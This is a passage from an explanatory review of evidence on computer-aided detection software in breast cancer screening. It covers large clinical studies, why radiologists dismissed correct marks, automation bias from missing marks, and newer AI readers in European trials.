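The one-time rise also does not justify extra false alarms. A woman recalled because of a false mark one year can be recalled because of another the next, so any loss of specificity continues for as long as the facility uses the software.

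### Were the cancers smaller?

If CAD leads to earlier diagnosis, the cancers it helps to find should be smaller and less advanced. Fenton's team checked this in the 2011 study, and Fenton told Diagnostic Imaging that the cancers were of similar stage and size with and without the software. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) reported that sensitivity for invasive cancer was also similar. According to MDedge, Fenton's team concluded that CAD, as radiologists were using it, might have little or no effect on deaths from breast cancer.

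This is evidence against a large benefit, but a small one could have gone undetected. In the worked example above, the software brings forward a tenth of diagnoses, which would be about 100 of the 1,013 cancers in Fenton's CAD group. If a year's delay would have moved a quarter of those to a later stage, the share of cancers diagnosed early would rise by 2.5 percentage points, but chance alone could shift that share by nearly three points in either direction.

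Fenton's third study, in 2013, was better able to detect a small shift, and it found one. His team used Medicare records, which cover older Americans and had grown useful for this purpose because Medicare began paying for CAD in 2001. They followed 163,099 women aged 67 to 89 who had 409,459 mammograms. Yee, in *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*, reported the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome with the software to the odds without it, so that 1 means no difference:

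| Outcome | Odds ratio with CAD |
|---|---|
| DCIS | 1.17 |
| Stage I invasive cancer (small and not spread, or barely) | 1.06 |
| Stage II to IV invasive cancer (larger or further spread) | 0.92 |
| Further diagnostic mammogram | 1.28 |
| Breast ultrasound | 1.07 |
| Breast biopsy | 1.10 |

The total number of invasive cancers was the same with and without CAD, but more were at stage I and fewer at later stages when CAD was used. This is what the benefit Nishikawa predicted would look like. Fenton's team included this result in their conclusions, but headlines about the study mostly stressed its other findings.

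Another possible explanation is screening frequency, since women who have mammograms more often tend to have their cancers diagnosed earlier, with or without software. In the 2007 study, before the software arrived, 72% of women at the facilities that later adopted CAD had had a mammogram in the previous 9 to 20 months, compared with 49% at facilities that never did. If the Medicare patients differed in a similar way and the statistical adjustment did not fully remove the difference, facilities with CAD would have diagnosed cancers earlier even without the software. Fenton's team acknowledged that unmeasured differences might remain and that they had followed the women only briefly.

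The rise in DCIS is harder to interpret. If every additional case would soon have become invasive, finding and treating it should reduce the number of invasive cancers later. There was no such reduction in the Medicare study, although its follow-up was probably too short for one to appear. Fenton was especially doubtful of the benefit in this age group. He told Yee that treating DCIS in a woman in her forties will probably prevent an invasive cancer at some point, but an 80-year-old may not live long enough to benefit.

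### Digital images and the same radiologists

The next large study included no film mammograms or early software. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) analysed 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists at 66 facilities read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for 495,818 of them. Kaiser Permanente Washington announced the study's headline result in 2015.

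| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Recall rate | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| of which invasive | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| of which DCIS | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Only the difference in DCIS was statistically significant. Lehman and colleagues did not find the increase in false alarms that Fenton had found, so the critics who blamed that increase on old software or film may well have been right. But CAD did not improve sensitivity even with the newer technology. The results did not change when the researchers excluded each radiologist's first year of using CAD.

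The equal detection rates are weak evidence against CAD, because most of these facilities were probably past the first-year rise. The interval cancers are more informative, because there should have been fewer of them with CAD if the software were catching cancers that would otherwise have appeared between screens. There were slightly more, although the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.87 to 1.50) is compatible with a modest reduction.

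Lehman and colleagues did not assign women to CAD at random, and they acknowledged that radiologists might have used it more for difficult mammograms, which would make it look worse than it was. I expect this to matter little for the 164 radiologists who either always or never used CAD, since they were not choosing case by case. Differences between the facilities matter more. A third of the women whose mammograms were read without CAD were Asian or Pacific Islander, compared with 7% of those whose mammograms were read with it. The women in the group without CAD were also less likely to have been screened the year before. The researchers adjusted for both differences.

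A further analysis removed differences between radiologists by including only the 107 who had read mammograms both with and without the software, often because they worked at several sites. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Taken at face value, this means the same radiologists missed a larger share of cancers when they used the software.

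Lehman and colleagues said this result concerned them but urged caution because it came from a subgroup. Their caution was warranted, because the result depends on a difference of about 14 cancers and the upper end of the confidence interval almost reaches 1. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 225 cancers at the cancer rate of the whole group without CAD. They would have missed about 24 of these, compared with about 38 at their lower sensitivity with CAD. Other experiments, which tested how readers treat cancers that the software leaves unmarked, make it plausible that CAD can cause misses, but this comparison cannot establish it.

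### Where the software replaced a person

The most favourable large study came from England, where two people normally read each mammogram. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen and her colleagues tested whether one reader with CAD could do as well as two without it. They randomly assigned 31,057 women at three centres. Most of them, 28,204 in the final analysis, had their films read both ways, so the researchers could compare the methods on the same women.

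Two readers found 199 of the 227 cancers detected in this group, and one reader with the software found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% with two readers and 3.9% with one reader and the software, a difference of about 140 women. NEJM Clinician reported that tumours detected by only one method were similar in type, size, grade and spread to the lymph nodes.

The totals nearly matched, but the two methods often found different cancers. Both methods found 170 of the cancers, only double reading found another 29, and only the single reader with CAD found the other 28. For a quarter of the cancers, detection therefore depended on the method used. Cardiovascular Business later reported on a follow-up paper that examined these cancers and described neither method as infallible.

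The trial had some strengths. It used a newer version of the ImageChecker than Fenton's 2007 study, and 27 trained readers took part, eight of them radiographers, according to AuntMinnie (2008). The researchers withheld the software's marks for a small share of cases, and the readers knew this could happen. Because they could not count on the software, they had a reason to do the first reading properly. That first reading is the weak point of the sequential studies.

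The trial did not test one reader working without the software, so it could not measure how much the software contributed. AuntMinnie put the usual gain from a second reader at 4% to 14%, and if one reader with CAD matches two readers, CAD should add about as much. But the two methods disagreed on 57 cancers, so chance could hide a difference of about 15 cancers in either direction. The results are consistent with one reader using CAD finding up to 8% fewer cancers than two readers. If a second reader adds only 4% or 5%, they are also consistent with the software adding nothing.

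The British and American findings conflict less than they seem to, because the software had a different role in each country. In England it would replace a second reader, so it would save labour in a programme short of readers, and it only had to avoid reducing the number of cancers found. In the United States one radiologist already read alone, so the software saved no labour and was useful only if it helped find more cancers.

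The conditions also differed. British readers recalled fewer than 4% of women, while American radiologists recalled around 10%, so the British had more borderline findings that a mark could prompt them to reconsider. The English programme invites women every three years, while American women often return after one, so a cancer missed in England goes longer before the next screening can find it. Gilbert's readers also followed a trial protocol, whereas nobody checked whether the radiologists in Fenton's and Lehman's studies looked at the marks at the right time.

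Even in Europe, the case for replacing the second reader with CAD was weak. Gilbert herself wanted another reader to settle doubtful recalls when a programme used CAD. Taylor and Potts preferred two human readers with that kind of arbitration, which raised the detection rate and lowered the recall rate. Azavedo and colleagues read 53 articles in full in their search for studies comparing CAD with double reading, and only four met their criteria.

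### What the studies support together

| Study | Comparison | Cancers found | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freer and Ulissey, 2001 | Same reader before and after seeing the marks | 41, then 49 | 6.5%, then 7.7% |
| Gur, 2004 | Same practice before and after adopting CAD | 3.49, then 3.55 per 1,000 | 11.4% in both periods |
| Morton, 2006 | Same reader before and after seeing the marks | 105, then 113 | Rose to 10.8% |
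| Fenton, 2007 | Seven facilities before and after adopting CAD | 4.15, then 4.20 per 1,000 | 10.1%, then 13.2% |
| Gilbert, 2008 | Two readers, then one reader with CAD, on the same women | 199 and 198 | 3.4% and 3.9% |
| Fenton, 2011 | 25 facilities before and after adopting CAD | No gain in sensitivity | 8.4%, then 8.9% |
| Lehman and colleagues, 2015 | Mammograms read without and with CAD | 4.1 per 1,000 in both groups | 9.1% and 8.7% |

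The software's marks sometimes lead a radiologist to a cancer. Freer and Ulissey's study and Morton's together recorded 16 such cancers in about 34,000 mammograms, or roughly one in 2,100. Most of these cancers would probably have been found at a later screen, and the Medicare data suggest that a few may have been found at an earlier stage because of the marks.

Lehman's study leaves little room for a larger benefit. At the most favourable end of its confidence interval, sensitivity rises from 87.3% to about 88.3%. With five cancers per 1,000 women, that is one fewer missed cancer for every 20,000 women screened. Levman's objection means that this figure leaves out cancers that the next mammogram would have found, so it puts an upper limit on the interval cancers the software prevented but is weaker evidence about earlier diagnosis.

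The additional DCIS is the most consistent difference, appearing in all of Fenton's studies and in Lehman's. DCIS often shows up on a mammogram as tiny specks of calcium, and *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which CAD was better at detecting them. The benefit of finding more DCIS depends on how many of those lesions would have become dangerous, and none of these studies followed women long enough to learn that.

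False alarms rose sharply with the first software, slightly in the larger film study, and not at all with digital images. A facility that bought CAD in 2010 probably did its patients little harm, but it had no good evidence that CAD helped them.

None of these studies randomly assigned women to a single radiologist with or without the software, though that was the choice American facilities faced. In an editorial on Fenton's 2007 study, Ferris Hall of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston wrote that larger controlled trials should measure deaths, but predicted that new technology would make those trials obsolete before they produced conclusive results. By then radiologists had been using the software on patients for nearly nine years.

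## Why readers dismissed correct marks

In the approval studies, the software marked most of the missed cancers that a panel thought worth investigating. In the sequential studies in clinics, its marks led radiologists to about one extra cancer in every 2,100 mammograms. Part of this gap arose because radiologists looked at correctly marked cancers and decided they were harmless.

### One useful mark among thousands

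Lehman and colleagues calculated what radiologists would have to do with the marks even if the most optimistic claims for CAD were true:

1. Without software, radiologists find 4 to 5 cancers in every 1,000 women they screen.
2. A gain of 20%, the best that any sequential study had reported, would add about one cancer.
3. On the same 1,000 women, the software would make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.
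4. The radiologist would have to act on the one mark that mattered and reject thousands of others.

*In CAD We Trust?* (Yeager, 2012) reports a similar figure from Nishikawa. He assumed that 1,000 women would have four cancers, that the radiologist would miss one of them, and that there would be an average of half a false mark per image. With four images per woman, that is 2,000 false marks for every useful one. A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year would see at most five useful marks and at least 10,000 false ones.

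A radiologist can act on only a few of the false marks without calling back too many women. US radiologists call back about 28 women for each cancer they find, based on the rounded table of 1,000 women earlier. At that rate, a radiologist could act on about 27 false marks for the one extra cancer, and would have to reject nearly 99% of the false marks. The radiologists in Freer and Ulissey's study rejected 97.4% of all marks, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*.

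The sensitivity that manufacturers measured on sets of known cancers doesn't measure the burden of false marks, because it counts only women who have the disease. Software that marks 77% of missed cancers has a sensitivity of 77% whether it puts no marks or ten marks on each healthy woman's mammogram.

A test set with a high proportion of cancers also makes a mark look more informative than it is in ordinary screening. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reports that 64% of normal mammograms had at least one mark. Suppose that software marks normal mammograms at this rate and also marks every cancer. In a test set where half the women have cancer, a marked mammogram has a 61% chance of showing cancer. In ordinary screening, where 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, the chance is 0.8%, barely higher than the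 0.5% among all women screened.

### What radiologists did with correct marks

Nishikawa, who had defended CAD against the before-and-after studies, also measured how well radiologists used it. In *Clinically missed cancer*, Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) had eight radiologists read 300 film mammograms. In 66 of these, a radiologist had missed a cancer in the clinic, and the other 234 came from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years. With CAD, the eight radiologists' sensitivity rose by 9.9% and their recall rate by 12.1%, but they ignored 71% of its correct marks on cancers they had missed.

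An earlier account of the experiment, Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, reported a sensitivity of 58% before radiologists saw the marks and 64% after. If acting on 29% of the useful marks added six percentage points, acting on all of them would have added about 21, raising sensitivity to about 79%. The radiologists handled the roughly 600 false marks well, as recalls among the 234 healthy women rose only from 76 to 85.

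Under these conditions, the radiologists rejected most of the correct marks even though they saw only about nine false marks for every missed cancer. In ordinary screening there are at least 2,000, so radiologists in a clinic have more reason to dismiss the marks.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003) describes an Italian experiment in which 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that a screening programme had reported as negative. Thirty-one of the women had developed cancer within two years, and in 11 of them, a reviewer who did not know the outcome still found the abnormality clear enough to warrant further tests. Ciatto and colleagues thought that tired or inattentive readers had probably missed these 11, so a CAD mark should help most in such cases.

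The software, from the company that made Second Look, marked 10 of the 11 cancers. The radiologists found 50.2% of these cancers without the marks and 62.6% with the marks. If they had acted on every correct mark, they would have found at least 90.9%. They gained 12 percentage points of a possible 41 or more, so they acted on at most 30% of the useful marks.

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of computer-aided detection systems on radiologist accuracy with digital mammography*, ran the experiment with digital images and newer software. Fourteen radiologists read 300 cases with and without Second Look, and 15 others read a different 300 with and without the ImageChecker. Half the cases in each set were cancers. Yee (2014), in *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance*, gave the detailed results:

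| | Second Look | ImageChecker |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the software alone | 75% | 73% |
| Radiologists' sensitivity without the software | 49% | 51% |
| Radiologists' sensitivity with it | 51% | 53% |
| Radiologists' specificity without the software | 89% | 87% |
| Radiologists' specificity with it | 87% | 86% |
| Cases in which the radiologist's cancer rating stayed the same | 97.6% | 98% |

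None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The software's sensitivity was 26 points higher than the radiologists' in one group and 22 points higher in the other, so in each group it must have marked cancers that the average radiologist missed, amounting to at least that share of all cancers. The radiologists' sensitivity rose by two points when they used the software. If the study counted a detected cancer in the same way for software and radiologists, they acted on fewer than one in ten of the marks on cancers they would otherwise have missed.

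Individual radiologists differed widely from these averages. Four in each of Cole's groups improved significantly, and the improvement was unrelated to experience. In Ciatto's experiment, two of the 19 radiologists gained nothing and one gained 29 points. A radiologist's unaided sensitivity did not predict the gain.

Some studies may understate how often radiologists dismiss correct marks that offer new information. In the study by Gilbert and colleagues, eight British readers reread 10,096 mammograms from 1996. They recalled 97 of the 119 women whose cancer the software had correctly marked and dismissed the marks for the other 22. But the original readers had found 80 of the 119 cancers in 1996 without software, so marks on those added little. The other 39 were found later. If all 22 dismissals were among those 39, the readers dismissed 56% of the marks that offered new information.

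The manufacturers had assumed that radiologists would act on correct marks much more often than they did. The ImageChecker's estimated 77% reduction in missed cancers was based on radiologists acting on every correct mark, and Second Look's estimated 26% reduction was based on them acting on 72%. At the 29% that Nishikawa measured, the reduction falls to 22% for the ImageChecker and just over 10% for Second Look. The comparison is fair because radiologists in the clinic had already missed the cancers in both Nishikawa's study and the approval studies.

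### Seeing a cancer and judging it

A mark can direct a radiologist to a cancer they overlooked, but it gives them little reason to reconsider a spot they have already examined and judged harmless. It shows only that the program's score for that spot passed a threshold, and a healthy woman's mammogram has two or more such spots on average.

FDA's announcement for the ImageChecker allowed for this by crediting the software only with finding overlooked cancers. But the shadows that radiologists overlook are often faint enough for them to dismiss even when marked, so it was a mistake to assume that an overlooked cancer is easy to recognise once someone points to it. Nishikawa's 71% therefore shows that pointing to the cancers was usually not enough, but not how the radiologists originally missed them.

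Radiologists had an understandable reason to dismiss some correct marks. Those in Nishikawa's experiment were twice as likely to reject a correct mark when the lesion was visible on both X-ray views but the software had marked it on only one. Overlapping normal tissue can look like a mass on one view and be absent on the other, so a mark on a single view resembles a typical false alarm. Yet in a study of digital mammograms that Stamatia Destounis presented at the same meeting, the software marked 65% of masses on only one view.

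The same pattern appears outside mammography. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, doctors reading chest X-rays missed 117 lesions and corrected 78 of those misses after seeing newer software's output. They corrected 74% of their misses on distinct lesions and 55% on obscure ones. Experts and non-experts corrected about the same share, so doctors with more training in reading X-rays were no more receptive to the software.

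### Abnormal cells on Papnet's screen

Papnet's technologists faced a similar task. The Air Force study involved about 700,000 images, at 128 per slide, and led the laboratory to reclassify six slides. In Sydney, technologists went through about seven million images to find 22 women with confirmed serious precancer, or about one woman for every 318,000 images.

When Papnet missed an abnormal smear, either the networks had left out the abnormal cells or the technologist had seen them and judged them normal. The Sydney laboratory's test on known abnormal smears could not distinguish these causes. Its cytologists called 112 of 898 milder abnormalities normal, but the networks or the original diagnoses may have been at fault in some of these cases. The Manchester trial of Papnet's successors did distinguish the two causes. When machine-guided reading missed an abnormality that manual reading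 had found, the selected fields usually contained the abnormal cells. Recognising those cells was harder than finding them, and it was left to someone who had to look at thousands of normal ones.

### Changing what the reader sees

The obvious remedy is to reduce the number of false marks. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* attributes CAD's disappointing results to its one to two false marks per case. But raising the threshold for a mark also removes some correct marks, probably on subtle cancers, which are the ones radiologists most need help with. Nishikawa told Yeager that radiologists also expect the software to mark anything that looks suspicious, including harmless things, and when it doesn't, they conclude that it misses cancers. Removing marks on harmless things may therefore make the software more accurate but less trusted.

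Another remedy is to show how highly the software scored each place it marked. The version of the ImageChecker that Gilbert and colleagues tested drew larger marks where the score was higher. Readers recalled 94% of cancers with a large mark on a mass and 71% of those with a small one. They also recalled healthy women more often when the mark was large. For mass marks, the rates were 10% and 5%. High scores usually go to conspicuous lesions, which readers might have recalled anyway, so these figures cannot show how much the size of the mark influenced them.

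Radiologists would also have to interpret a displayed probability correctly. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, gave 28 radiologists the prevalence of cancer, the software's hit rate and its false-alarm rate, and asked how likely cancer was after a positive or negative result. The radiologists overestimated the likelihood by 30 percentage points on average, and the prevalence had no significant effect on their answers. Only three of them specialised in mammography, and none saw an image. Still, they erred towards believing the software, so poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain why radiologists dismissed correct marks in practice. A score would be most useful if the software had already accounted for how rare cancer is.

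Researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen tested software that showed nothing until the radiologist clicked on a place that looked doubtful, and then gave its assessment of that place. Radiologists were significantly better at detecting masses with the software, and the average reading time hardly changed, at 85.9 seconds per case against 84.7 without it. The method helps with misjudgements because radiologists get an opinion where they are undecided. It cannot help with a cancer they never noticed, because they have no reason to click there.

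Nishikawa also recommended that each facility review the cancers it had missed and check which ones the software had marked. Radiologists quickly learn when a mark was false, but without such a review they rarely learn that they rejected a correct one. Gilbert's English trial of CAD as a replacement for the second reader provided an example of this kind of review. According to AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?*, the reader using CAD had ignored 16 correctly marked cancers out of 201, and the researchers found no obvious pattern among them.

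### How often readers override current AI

Newer software, which learns from large collections of mammograms, makes far fewer false alarms. Three European studies recorded what happened when it flagged an examination that one or more radiologists had considered normal:

| Study | Who had called the examination normal | Examinations flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found | Flags per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
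| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Both radiologists | 1,886 | 86 (5%) | 19 | 99 |
| Lehnen and colleagues, Germany | Both radiologists | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 | 86 |
| PRAIM, Germany | The radiologist who saw the alert | 2,233 | 541 (24%) | 204 | 11 |

The older software marked 64% of normal mammograms, so radiologists would have had to review about 640 marked examinations per 1,000 women to find one extra cancer. Newer systems have cut that number to fewer than 100, but radiologists still dismiss most of the marks.

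In the Swedish trial, two radiologists and the software read each mammogram independently, and a consensus discussion then decided whom to recall. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) found that 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist were recalled, compared with 4.6% of those flagged only by the software. Among the recalled women, 3.4% of those flagged by only one radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged only by the software.

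The 22% applies only to the 86 women whose images persuaded the radiologists to recall them, so it is not strong evidence that the radiologists should have trusted the software more. The other 1,800 may have had much less suspicious images. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers acknowledged that the low recall rate might reflect less obvious signs rather than mistrust. They planned to count the interval cancers among the women sent home, which would show how many of those decisions were wrong.

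Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added software to the usual two readers for 15,356 women. Cases sent to the consensus discussion rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls rose from 689 to 838. The radiologists therefore dismissed 712 of the 861 additional cases, or 83%. Detection rose by ten cancers, or 9.5%, with about 15 extra recalls for each additional cancer. Nine of the ten were invasive, all of a type that tends to grow slowly.

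The PRAIM study combined several of the proposed remedies. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) describes software that shows an alert only after a radiologist has called a highly suspicious examination normal. Radiologists saw fewer than nine alerts per 1,000 women, compared with at least 2,000 false marks from the old software. They changed their assessment after 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts and rejected the other 52%. The 204 cancers found after these changes probably overstate the gain, because a second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have caught some of them. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet know how many of the rejected alerts were correct, and expected to find out only after two to three years of follow-up.

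In an eye-tracking study reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), radiologists looked more briefly at places that the AI had wrongly flagged, so they were evidently good at discarding false alarms. Correct flags did not change how they looked at the image, and they inspected cancers no more closely when the AI had flagged them.

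## Why readers missed cancers the machine did not mark

If radiologists followed the label and read the films as carefully as they would have without the mammography software, the software could only add recalls. But a radiologist who knows that a second check is coming may search less thoroughly. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) call this possibility a "safety-net" effect in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* A radiologist who looks at the marks first, against the instructions, may neglect the rest of the image, and one who hesitates over a faint shadow may take the lack of a mark there as evidence that it is harmless. These are all forms of automation bias, which means giving too much weight to a machine's output or lack of output, and all can lead a radiologist to miss a cancer they would have found alone.

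### Cases the software got wrong

A group at City University in London came across the problem by accident. An earlier British study had 50 readers judge 180 mammograms both with and without the ImageChecker, and found no significant difference in their average sensitivity or specificity. The City group wanted to know what readers do when the software fails, but the earlier study included only about 16 cancers that the software had not marked correctly. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had marked 10 of the cancers in the right place and 11 only in the wrong place, and had left nine unmarked.

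Twenty readers from the earlier study read the new set with the software's output. The researchers did not tell them that the software would do much worse this time. The readers found 52% of the cancers, down from 76% with the software in the earlier study. To check whether the new cases were harder, the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without the software. Those readers found 68%.

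| | With the software's output | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked in the right place | 81% recalled | 90% recalled |
| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% recalled | 66% recalled |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% recalled | 46% recalled |
| 30 healthy women | 90% correctly not recalled | 86% correctly not recalled |

Six experienced readers later reviewed the cancers knowing where each one was, and the researchers concluded that six of the 30 were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six cancers, overall sensitivity was 61% against 73%, and sensitivity for unmarked cancers was 33% against 54%.

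Some readers did not notice that the software was failing. Only ten returned the final questionnaire, but four of them thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found the marks more useful than in the earlier study because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

The main weakness is that the two groups were different people, and the researchers could not assign them at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The group with the software also did nine points worse on the ten cancers that the software had marked correctly. That difference was not statistically significant, but it may mean that these readers were generally less willing to recall anyone, which would also explain their higher specificity. If the two groups differed by nine points on every kind of cancer, the missing marks would account for about 16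 points of the gap on unmarked cancers, and the misplaced marks for only about four points of the gap on cancers marked in the wrong place. Mammograms with no marks would then have misled readers more than those with marks in the wrong place.

Alberdi and colleagues suggested that when there were no marks, readers may have stopped searching too early or dismissed an abnormality they had seen. The earlier study gives some support to the second explanation. Readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman without the software tended to move towards not recalling her when they had its output. The software had marked most normal mammograms, so a film with no marks stood out. Readers seem to have used the software as a second opinion on whether a doubtful spot was cancer, although its makers had designed it only to point out places to check.

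### The same radiologists, with and without marks

To avoid comparing different people, Stephen Taplin and colleagues in Seattle had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, six months apart, once with CAD and once without. Two-thirds of the mammograms came from women who developed breast cancer within two years. According to Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, the radiologists found 63.2% of the cancers diagnosed within a year unaided and 62% with CAD, so on average CAD seemed to make no difference.

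The average combined different results for marked and unmarked cancers. Radiologists found 82.7% of the marked cancers unaided and 83.1% with CAD. For unmarked cancers, the rate fell from 37.4% unaided to 30.1% with CAD, a loss of about a fifth of those they would otherwise have caught. The pattern was similar for cancers diagnosed in the second year, and in both periods the effect of CAD differed significantly between marked and unmarked lesions. According to Lehman and colleagues, the losses were among visible lesions without specks of calcium. These are the masses and distortions that radiologists most often overlook and that the software was worse at finding.

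Taplin thought the radiologists might have been deferring to the software, and concluded that "it is hard to ignore the technology." This is stronger evidence than the City experiment because each radiologist was compared with themselves. The effect was also smaller, seven points instead of 25, in a set that had not been chosen for the software's failures. The published figures are averages over all 19 radiologists, so they do not show whether the weaker or the stronger ones were affected more.

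### How marks change where people look

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, tested the explanation that people stop searching too early. They tracked the eyes of 47 people with no medical training as they looked for a target hidden in a noisy image. Some of the volunteers used simulated software that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distracting shapes.

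In one version of the task, the marks mainly showed where a target might be. People with marks did better overall than people who searched without help, but they missed unmarked targets more often. In another version, the marks gave information about whether a shape was the target. These marks brought no benefit, but they also didn't significantly increase misses of unmarked targets. In both versions, people with marks looked at a smaller share of the image.

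Looking at less of the image led to more misses only when people relied on the marks to tell them where to look. The volunteers had no expertise, so the experiment shows a general human tendency but cannot show whether training protects against it. Radiologists know what normal breast tissue looks like and can take in much of an image at a glance, unlike volunteers searching for an unfamiliar shape.

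### Which readers gain and which lose

The City group went back to the earlier British study to find out whether the software had helped some readers and hindered others, leaving no effect on average. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) scores each cancer's difficulty as the share of the 50 readers who missed it without the software. It scores each reader's ability as their sensitivity plus specificity without the software, minus 1. A reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

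A statistical model estimated how the software changed the chance of recall for each combination of reader and cancer. With the software, the 44 lower-scoring readers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to recall the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six highest-scoring readers were 14.5 points less likely to recall the 15 difficult ones (3.4 to 25.7). Without the software, those six had found 40% of the difficult cancers and the other readers 29%, so a loss of 14.5 points would leave the best readers no better than the others.

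The loss among the best readers may be partly due to chance. Povyakalo and colleagues ranked the readers by their unaided results and then compared those same results with the aided ones. Some of the top six were probably lucky in the unaided round, and lucky readers tend to do worse the next time, with or without the machine. For the same reason, readers with low scores tend to improve. The researchers thought this had little influence because a reader's score was not significantly related to their sensitivity (p = 0.08), but that is weak evidence with only 50 readers. They also chose the cut-off between the two groups after looking at the results, and the loss amounts to about 13 decisions out of 90. They described the analysis as exploratory, and its estimate of the size of the effect is unreliable.

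There is still good reason to expect the software to hurt skilled readers more than weaker ones on difficult cancers. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. The paper elsewhere gives the total marked as 45 rather than 41, but even if the other four were all difficult, the software would have marked only about half of that group. Weaker readers miss most of the difficult cancers anyway, so a missing mark makes little difference to them. Better readers find more of them unaided, so they have more to lose by deferring to the software.

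The same figures show why a missing mark can reassure radiologists when it shouldn't. Suppose a radiologist thinks a spot has a 10% chance of being cancer, and the software leaves seven in ten harmless spots of this kind unmarked. If the software marks cancers as reliably as it marked the easier ones, a missing mark lowers the chance to about 3%, and the radiologist is right to be reassured. If it marks them only as often as it marked the difficult ones, the chance stays at about 10%. Radiologists are most tempted to rely on the software when a cancer is difficult, which is when a missing mark is least informative.

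### A missed cancer or a stricter reader

Automation bias affects how a reader judges a particular mammogram. A machine can also shift a reader's threshold, which is how suspicious a mammogram must look before the reader recalls the woman. A reader with a stricter threshold recalls fewer women, both with and without cancer, whatever the machine has marked. A reader may also lose skill over months or years of relying on a machine, which researchers can detect only by testing the reader without the machine.

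The readers in the City experiment showed signs of both automation bias and a stricter threshold for recall. They did worst on the unmarked cancers, but they also recalled somewhat fewer women in every group. The threshold moved in different directions in American clinics. Radiologists in Fenton's first study recalled many more women after the software arrived, while the 107 radiologists in Lehman's study who read both with and without it recalled slightly fewer women and found a smaller share of cancers when they used it.

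A radiologist who becomes stricter about which findings to call suspicious is still just as able to tell cancer from healthy tissue. Lehman and colleagues estimated that ability on a scale where 1 is perfect, and found 0.84 with the software and 0.88 without it. This suggests that radiologists using the software were not simply stricter, although differences between the women screened with and without it may explain part of the gap.

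Marks may also change how sure a radiologist feels without changing the decision. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019) describes a study by Tchou and colleagues in which five radiologists read 267 cases. The software changed their confidence in 59 cases, raising it in 38 and lowering it in 21, but changed their conclusion in only five. If a reader's confidence drops when judging a doubtful cancer, the effect may not appear in the recall figures until the next borderline case.

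### What the effect could cost in a clinic

All the experiments with wrong or missing marks used test sets with a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening, and the City set also had far more software failures. For a rough estimate of the effect in practice, suppose that 5 in 1,000 women have cancer and the software marks four of the five. If radiologists' detection rate for unmarked cancers falls by seven percentage points, as in Taplin's experiment, they miss one more cancer for every 14,000 women screened. If it falls by 25 points, as in the City experiment, they miss one more for every 4,000.

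In the sequential studies, the marks led radiologists to one extra cancer for every 2,100 women. The cancers that radiologists missed because the software did not mark them would cancel between a seventh and a half of that gain. The sequential studies could not detect these losses because their baseline came from radiologists who expected the marks. The losses may be one reason why studies comparing clinics with and without the software found less benefit, along with the one-time rise in detection that Nishikawa described.

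Some evidence from more realistic conditions is reassuring. In the British study of 10,096 mammograms, the readers recalled 29 of the 193 cancers that the software had not marked in the right place. Gilbert and colleagues took this to mean that a missing mark had not misled them. But the same readers never judged those 193 mammograms without the software, so we don't know whether they would have found more without it. Their training may have helped them avoid being misled. They spent two months practising with the software on sets in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%, so they saw its misses and false marks under conditions close to those of screening.

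### Wrong suggestions from current AI

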